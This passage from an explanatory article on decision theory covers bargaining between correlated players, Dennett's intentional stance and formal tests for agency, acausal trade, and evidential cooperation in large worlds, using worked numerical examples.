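Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies this problem for correlated players who want different things. He shows that to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one player without harming another, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. They still have to agree on the weights. He suggests they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a compromise. For Ann and Bob, the product is 3h × (100 − h), where h is Ann's hours. It is highest at h = 50, so they would divide the time equally.

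Treutlein extends Spohn's theory to players who are uncertain about each other's values, and proves that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium when the outcome without a compromise is a Nash equilibrium. But every other outcome that improves on that Nash equilibrium for everyone is also a dependency equilibrium, so players have no reason within the theory to prefer the bargaining solution. It is also unclear what the outcome without a compromise would be for players who never negotiate. With more than two players, some may do better by cooperating only among themselves.

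### Players who won't compromise

A player could decide to ask for a fair share and refuse anything much worse. DiGiovanni, who is mainly concerned with bargaining between advanced AI systems, argues that this solves the problem only if the other players do the same or adjust their demands to that player's. Some may deliberately avoid adjusting, because this may get them more from players who do adjust.

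Updateless choice doesn't remove this incentive. If two updateless drivers each choose a policy without taking the other's into account, they are playing an ordinary game of chicken. Suppose each thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to swerve, whatever she does. Going straight is then worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, compared with 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 for swerving. Both go straight and crash. They would both have swerved if each had followed EDT and been 90 per cent sure that the other would make the same choice, so the problem is that their theory doesn't guarantee that their choices are correlated.

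Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage. A player whose offer is rejected makes another that is worse for herself and slightly worse for the other player, and keeps doing so until their offers meet. They waste some of what they could have shared, but avoid a fight, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand. DiGiovanni objects that a player who expects the other to back down may refuse to take part, thinking that making conflict less harmful would only encourage the other to ask for more.

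In the same discussion, interstice pointed out that players can have reasons for moderation that don't depend on any correlation. A player might read the other's code and see that it rejects high demands, or know from experience that most players accept only roughly fair offers. DiGiovanni answered that someone committed to a high demand can use the same argument, since she can expect others to see her commitment and give way. Reading each other's code helps in the prisoner's dilemma because both players want to reach the same outcome, but in chicken it can reward whichever driver first makes herself unable to swerve.

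## Treating unobservable parts of the world as agents

A driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver coming towards her, but Leslie's man knows that he has a double in another half of the universe only because the story stipulates it. In real life nobody has observed such a double, and nobody could if it were too far away for light to travel between them. Anyone who hopes to cooperate with such beings has to infer everything about them, including whether they exist. To see how much she can infer, it helps to ask what makes it reasonable to treat something as an agent when we can watch what it does.

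### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do:

- **Physical stance:** find out what the system consists of and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- **Design stance:** assume that the system will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
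- **Intentional stance:** treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The beliefs a system ought to have are mostly truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Its desires start with things like survival, food, comfort and avoiding pain, and extend to whatever it believes are the best means to them. Expected utility theory can make predictions based on these beliefs and desires more precise by replacing the beliefs with probabilities and the desires with utilities.

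The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour. Suppose we overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, to pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines Martians who could make the same prediction by tracking every particle involved. He thinks they would miss something real if they did not see the people as agents. For example, they would not see that a stockbroker could order the same shares with countless different movements of his fingers and voice, and that the market would respond in the same way to all of them.

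According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. It works well for people and chess computers, and a little for thermostats. If two interpretations of a person work equally well, and better than any others, there may be no further fact about which is right.

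One worry is that this test is too easy to pass, since a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent who believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that the intentional stance gives us no new predictions about the lectern, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

### Formal versions of the stance

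The lectern's problem is very general. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider a theorist who knows how a system would behave given any sequence of inputs. She looks for an imaginary environment and a success condition for which this behaviour would be the best way to succeed at least once. The environment represents what the system believes about the world, and the success condition represents its goal. A system that fits such a description maximises expected utility, if succeeding at least once has utility 1 and never succeeding has utility 0.

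Every system fits some description of this kind, because the theorist can suppose that success is certain whatever the system does, which makes all behaviour equally good. Requiring the behaviour to be the only best way to succeed excludes very little. For any system that never acts randomly, the theorist can imagine an environment in which a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because it means that being the best way to pursue some goal is not special to agents' behaviour.

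Unless a system has limited memory, a random policy, like a mixed strategy, can be best only if the definite policies it mixes are equally good. Suppose a driver can get home only by going straight on at the first junction and turning at the second, but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns or never turns, she won't get home. If she turns with probability ½ at each junction, she has a one in four chance of getting home, which is the best she can do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a version of this case to show that random behaviour can be uniquely best for a system with limited memory.

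The theorist also can't infer a system's beliefs without making assumptions about its goals. In another example from the 2024 paper, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding immediately and moving to environment X, and otherwise moves to environment Y. It can't tell which environment it is in. Act A brings success in X and act B brings success in Y. If the agent wants to succeed at least once, it should choose B. Choosing A gives it a 90 per cent chance of doing so, but choosing B makes it certain, because the agent has already succeeded if it is in X. An observer who thought the agent wanted to succeed on its next move would wrongly conclude that it believed it was in Y.

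Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to tell agents from other systems by using Bayes' rule. They compare two kinds of explanation for what a system does. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an "agent" pursues a goal. Each kind starts with a probability of one half. After some observations, the probability that the system is an agent is:

P(agent) = (probability of the behaviour if it is an agent) / (that probability + probability of the behaviour if it is a device)

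Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons. If it is a device, its next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion possible rules. Both explanations allow for occasional mistakes. Suppose the triangle moves up ten times through empty cells towards the red balloon, and that moving up brings it no closer to the others. Their formulas give this behaviour a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent and 1/286 if it is a device, so it is about 87 per cent likely to be an agent. If the same ten moves had taken it away from every balloon, the probability that it is an agent would be less than 3 per cent.

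McGregor and colleagues question whether this method can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since some goal will fit whatever a system does. The method can partly avoid this problem by giving less weight to complicated goals. A program that plays Go well may contain a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description. Saying that the lectern wants to stay exactly where it is doesn't shorten its description in this way. The result then depends on which descriptions the observer counts as simple, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

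In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo propose checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting on them to achieve a goal, instead of comparing predictions. No definition is generally accepted, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as yet to be found.

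| Approach | Test | What the theorist must know |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour | enough behaviour to check the predictions |
| Orseau and colleagues | a goal explains the behaviour better than a rule does | a record of some behaviour |
| McGregor and colleagues | the behaviour is the best way to reach some goal, given some beliefs | what the system would do after any inputs |
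| Biehl and Virgo | the system's inner workings fit a set of beliefs and a goal | its inner workings |

### When nobody can check the predictions

No one can apply these tests to a system she will never observe. If she has no behaviour to put into Orseau and colleagues' formula, both explanations fit equally well and the formula gives one half, which is just the assumption she started with. Her position is worse than it was with the lectern, because she at least knew what the lectern would do, whereas any beliefs and desires will fit behaviour that nobody has seen.

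There may still be agents in places we can't observe. On Dennett's view, whether the intentional stance would work for a system is an objective fact, so a distant creature could have beliefs even if nobody here ever found out. But our reasons for thinking it does have to come from things we have observed. Someone who has tested the stance on many dogs can be confident that a dog in a house she will never enter wants food. For civilisations too far away for their light to reach us, she can appeal to physics and to how evolution works, but she has only been able to study civilisations on one planet.

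Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, has suggested a different way to extend the intentional stance in forum comments. Things that have never interacted can still share an explanation, as two distant calculators do when they show the same sum. Nesov suggests that such an explanation can be an agent whose decisions jointly control everything it explains. This resembles FDT, in which a single function is responsible for the behaviour of all its copies. But the idea is not a developed theory. It leaves open how to find these explanations, which of the many possible ones to use, and what makes one of them an agent with its own goals. The last gap is serious because, by McGregor and colleagues' result, nearly anything can be given a goal.

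### An unknown state or another agent's choice

Treating something as an agent could affect a decision even if nobody can confirm that it is one. Suppose a ship full of settlers left Earth long ago and is now too far away to send or receive signals. Ann, who stayed behind, would like the settlers to keep a forest alive in their new home, and she values this at 10. She thinks they would like an old temple on Earth to survive, but maintaining it would leave her worse off by 2. Neither side will ever learn what the other did.

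Ann could think of the forest's survival as a state of the world, like the weather, with a fixed probability of 40 per cent, or as the settlers' choice. Like her, they must decide whether to do something for people they will never hear from. Suppose she then thinks they are 60 per cent likely to keep the forest alive if she maintains the temple, and 20 per cent likely if she doesn't. If she is equally likely to do either, the overall probability is still 40 per cent.

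Suppose also that a quarter of the difference between 60 and 20 per cent arises because some settlers may share her decision function, and the rest because they grew up in a similar culture. Under FDT, maintaining the temple then raises the probability that the forest survives by 10 percentage points, from 35 to 45 per cent.

| How Ann models the forest | Maintain the temple | Neglect it |
|---|---|---|
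| State with a fixed probability (all three theories) | 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Settlers' choice, CDT | 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Settlers' choice, EDT | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Settlers' choice, FDT | 0.45 × 10 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 |

CDT gives the same answer whichever way Ann models the forest, because maintaining the temple can't affect the forest. EDT's recommendation does change, but only because her choice is correlated with the settlers' choices. If the settlers decided by tossing a coin, they would still be agents, but her choice would be no evidence about theirs. A correlation with something that isn't an agent, such as a lesion, can also change what EDT recommends. Agency matters more directly to FDT, because only something that computes or models Ann's decision function can depend on its output, and rainfall does neither.

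The intentional stance might let Ann predict that the settlers want the temple to survive and believe that someone on Earth could maintain it, but this does not show that their choice is correlated with hers. A shopkeeper can predict a rival's prices very well by treating him as rational, while being sure that her own private decisions are no evidence about his. Ann therefore needs a separate reason to think that the settlers reason as she does. If they all follow CDT, for example, she can expect them not to help the forest for her sake. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Stuart Armstrong concludes that it would be foolish for anyone to cooperate with causal decision theorists in such a situation, because they would not cooperate in return.

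### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each agent does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same, although they can't communicate or affect each other. Unlike the players in an argument from superrationality, the agents don't have to be alike or want similar things.

Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* starts from a simple model in which agents are in separate rooms and each exists only with some probability. They have different utility functions and can act only in their own rooms, but each can sacrifice some of its utility to increase another's. They will never meet, and may not know what the others value.

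Suppose Ann is in one room and Bob may be in another. Ann wants as much wheat as possible to exist, wherever it is, and Bob wants barley. Ann's field can produce 4 sacks of wheat or 10 of barley, while Bob's can produce 4 sacks of barley or 10 of wheat. If each grows what they want, each gets 4 sacks. If each grows what the other wants, each gets 10. To decide whether to grow barley, Ann has to go through these steps:

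1. **Does Bob exist?** She thinks this is 80 per cent likely.
2. **What does he want?** If he exists, she thinks he is 75 per cent likely to want barley.
3. **What would he do if she acted for him?** If he exists and wants barley, she thinks he will grow wheat with probability 90 per cent if she grows barley, and 10 per cent if she doesn't.
4. **Is it worth it?** Growing barley raises the probability of wheat in the other room by 0.8 × 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48. This is worth 4.8 sacks to her, and it costs her 4.

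She assumes that if Bob doesn't exist, or wants something else, what happens in the other room is independent of what she does. EDT recommends growing barley by a small margin. If she were only 60 per cent confident that Bob existed, the trade would bring her 3.6 sacks in expectation, and EDT would recommend growing wheat. CDT recommends growing wheat in either case.

Bob has to go through the same steps. Ann knows that she exists, but Bob doesn't know this, and whether he trades with her depends on how likely he thinks it is. If he would give her only a 60 per cent chance of existing, and otherwise reasons as she does, he will grow barley whatever she does, so the difference in the third step is zero. She therefore has to estimate both how likely Bob is to exist and how likely he thinks it is that she does.

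The third step is the hardest to justify. Bob can't see Ann's field, so his choice depends on what he expects her to do. She might think she should grow wheat anyway, because if he expects barley she will get his 10 sacks as well as her own 4. A defender of acausal trade replies that Bob will foresee this too, if he is good at predicting her. This makes the case a version of Newcomb's problem, with Bob as the predictor. But Newcomb's predictor knew a lot about the agent, while Bob has only general ideas about what sorts of people might exist, so the figures of 90 and 10 per cent look very generous.

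The case is easier if only one side has to predict the other. Suppose Bob will live after Ann and find records of what she grew. Ann still has to predict Bob, but her growing barley can cause him to grow wheat, so CDT could recommend the trade. In a fully acausal trade, neither can observe what the other grew, so both have to predict.

Even two agents who are willing to trade may not trade with each other. *Anthropic decision theory* describes an imaginary mystical brand that compels each bearer to cooperate with all the others. Bearers of brand X don't have to cooperate with bearers of brand Y, even if the brands are otherwise identical. A common ancestor who cared about all the agents would want them to take every brand available. People who can commit themselves in advance could get the same result without brands, but strangers in separate rooms have no common ancestor to tell them which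 commitments to make.

Armstrong also leaves out trades with agents who might have existed but don't. Including them could change the theory completely. Suppose Ann chose as if she did not yet know whether she would want wheat or barley. She might then agree to increase whatever all possible agents want, weighted by how likely each was to exist, which would leave nothing to trade. This is updateless choice applied to an agent's own values, and Ann may reasonably ask why she should keep an agreement that gives her nothing she wants now.

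### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld set out in 2017, doesn't require anyone to predict Ann. It relies on there being a great many agents, some of whom decide in much the same way as she does. Treutlein explains the idea in roughly these steps:

1. The universe is probably very large or infinite, and contains vast numbers of civilisations that can't affect one another.
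2. Some of their members are similar enough to people on Earth that one person's choice is evidence about theirs.
3. These agents have different values, and some of them care about what happens outside their own part of the universe.
4. They can all do better if each gives some weight to the others' values. For example, spending more and more on a single goal in one place may achieve less and less.
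5. If Ann gives weight to other agents' values, she has evidence that they are doing the same for hers.

Let c be the loss to Ann's values if she helps, and let b be the gain to her values if all the other agents help. Suppose her decision to help raises each other agent's probability of helping by d. If there are N other agents and each contributes b/N, the expected gain is N × d × b/N = d × b. According to EDT, she should therefore help if d × b is greater than c.

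For example, let c be 4 and b be 5,000. If helping raises each agent's probability of helping by one percentage point, her values gain 50 and lose 4. Helping has a net benefit if the rise is more than 0.08 points. The result depends on d, the change in the others' probability of helping, and not on how likely they were to help in the first place. CDT sets d to zero because she affects none of them. FDT counts only the part of d that comes from agents who depend on her decision function.

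Whether the other agents decide together or separately doesn't affect the expectation, but it may matter to someone who dislikes risk. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each contributing 0.5 by helping, and Ann's decision to help raises their probability of helping from 1 to 2 per cent. If they decide separately, she can be fairly sure that about 200 will help instead of 100, so helping is a safe choice. If they all do the same thing, helping raises the chance of gaining 5,000 from 1 to 2 per cent. Under REU with r(p) = p², the value of helping is then 0.02² × 5,000 − 4 = −2 and the value of not helping is 0.01² × 5,000 = 0.5, so she shouldn't help.

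### What the simple formula leaves out

The number b is harder to estimate than it looks. If Ann's choice is evidence about agents with other values, it is probably also evidence about distant agents who share hers. When they help others, her values lose. Treutlein writes the expected utility of an agent with values of type t as follows, assuming that her utility is a sum of what happens in each part of the universe:

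EU = u(own actions) + (n − 1) × [P(t₁)·u(t₁) + … + P(tₖ)·u(tₖ)]

Here n is the number of agents, P(t₁) is the probability she gives to another agent's having values of type t₁, and u(t₁) is what such an agent achieves for her values. Her own type is one of the k types. If n is large, what she does in her own part of the universe hardly matters to the total. (The assumption fits someone who cares about the total amount of happiness, but not someone who cares about the average.)

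Suppose each agent who helps gives up 4 units of value by its own standards, and each helper whose values differ from Ann's produces 2 units by Ann's standards.

| Other agents who share Ann's values | Gain from those who don't | Loss from those who do | Net gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

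The value of b is 5,000 if there are 10,000 other agents and a quarter of them share her values. If more than a third do, b is negative, and she has no reason to help however strongly the agents' choices are correlated. She therefore has reason to help only if the others make decisions in a similar way to her and enough of them have different values.

Gains from cooperation can also shrink quickly when agents doubt that others with different values exist. Armstrong called this a "double decrease", and Treutlein analyses it in a model with two types of agent. Suppose each agent has one unit of resources, and spending a share x of it on either type's values produces √x units of value for that type. Both types assign the same probability to another agent being of the other type, and they agree on a symmetrical compromise.

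| Probability that another agent has the other values | Share that each agent gives to the other values | Gain compared with no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

At 25 per cent, for example, an agent who expects no cooperation gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 from each other agent on average. With the compromise she gets 0.75 × √0.9 + 0.25 × √0.1 = 0.79. Lower probabilities reduce the gain both because there are fewer partners and because each has less reason to contribute. Treutlein finds that gains fall more slowly if utility grows as the logarithm of the resources instead of the square root.

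The agents also have to settle on the same compromise without talking. Oesterheld suggested rescaling everyone's utilities to a common standard and maximising the sum. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated, which is one reason he prefers the Nash bargaining solution. That solution can still be unstable, since a group may gain by leaving. He proves that, under his assumptions about utility, a stable compromise always exists if a group that leaves must expect the remaining agents to respond with whichever of their efficient strategies is worst for the group. If the remaining agents go back to pursuing their own values instead, there may be no stable compromise, since cooperation between two agents can harm a third.

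### Objections to relying on agents nobody can observe

Many people first object that there are too many possible agents to consider. If only a minute fraction of civilisations care about the temple, Ann can't find out which ones they are or what they would do in return, and even an extremely intelligent being couldn't model them all. This objection is strong against trading with a particular partner like Bob, but weaker against ECL, which requires only a rough idea of which values are common, just as an insurer needs to know how many houses burn down but not which ones. Some defenders of acausal trade similarly suggest that agents could coordinate without modelling each other in detail, by following simple rules that many of them would work out independently, though this helps only if they arrive at the same rules.

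Another objection is that we have no evidence about these agents. Defenders answer that indirect evidence is still evidence, and that people often act on beliefs about things they will never see, as when someone gives money to a charity abroad and may never meet anyone it helps. The comparison is fair for the agents' existence, and perhaps for some of their desires. It is less convincing for d, the effect of Ann's choice on the probability of theirs. The charity can report what it did with her money, but no observation could show her whether distant agents' choices are correlated with hers. She has to estimate the correlation from the people around her, and as DiGiovanni argues, it may be weak even among people who accept the same decision theory.

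A third problem is that the agents might want opposite things. For every civilisation that would reward Ann for maintaining the temple, there might be another that would reward her for pulling it down. Critics compare this to an objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that there are many possible gods, and some might reward disbelief.

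These demands cancel out only if they are equally common and equally strong. Suppose that of every 100 agents, 12 want something preserved, 3 want it destroyed and the rest don't care. The difference of 9 still gives Ann a reason to preserve it. Dennett's rules for ascribing desires suggest that some wants are widespread, since evolved creatures will mostly want to survive and avoid pain. So defenders expect ECL to favour acts with broad appeal, such as helping others or preventing conflict. It gives little guidance about temples. Oesterheld thinks it may even give people a reason not to campaign for their own values, because people with opposing values would campaign too and their efforts might cancel out.

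Ann might think that d is tiny but b is so large that she should help anyway, and many people distrust any argument that depends on multiplying a very small probability by an enormous payoff. Defenders reply that the main premises of ECL are not at all improbable, since many people already believe that the universe is vast and that one should cooperate with a near-copy of oneself. This is a reason to take ECL seriously, but it doesn't support any particular value of d. If there are infinitely many agents, b may be infinite or, as in the Pasadena game, have no definite value. Armstrong avoids this problem by assuming a finite number of rooms. A causal theorist who cares about total happiness in an infinite universe also has a similar problem, because nothing she does changes an infinite total.

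Perhaps the most difficult objection concerns deep uncertainty, where an agent can't settle on a single probability or expected value. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that only causal effects matter, in which case some act is worth 2. If correlations matter too, she can say only that it is worth between −500 and 1,000. Assuming she can compare values across the two theories, the act's overall value is between 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 500 = −48.2 and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101.8. If she chooses by maxmin expected utility, she will turn down an act that seemed clearly worthwhile when she considered only its effects.

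Defenders point out that ordinary decisions also have unpredictable consequences, especially over the long term, so this isn't a special problem for ECL. They can also say that she should use a single best estimate. The midpoint of her range, 250, would make the act look excellent, but she has no evidence that favours it over any other value. She still faces the problem if she mostly accepts CDT. Even if she gives only a 1 per cent chance to the view that correlations matter, the act's value ranges from about −3 to 12. The act is worthwhile across the whole range only if that chance is below about 0.4 per cent.
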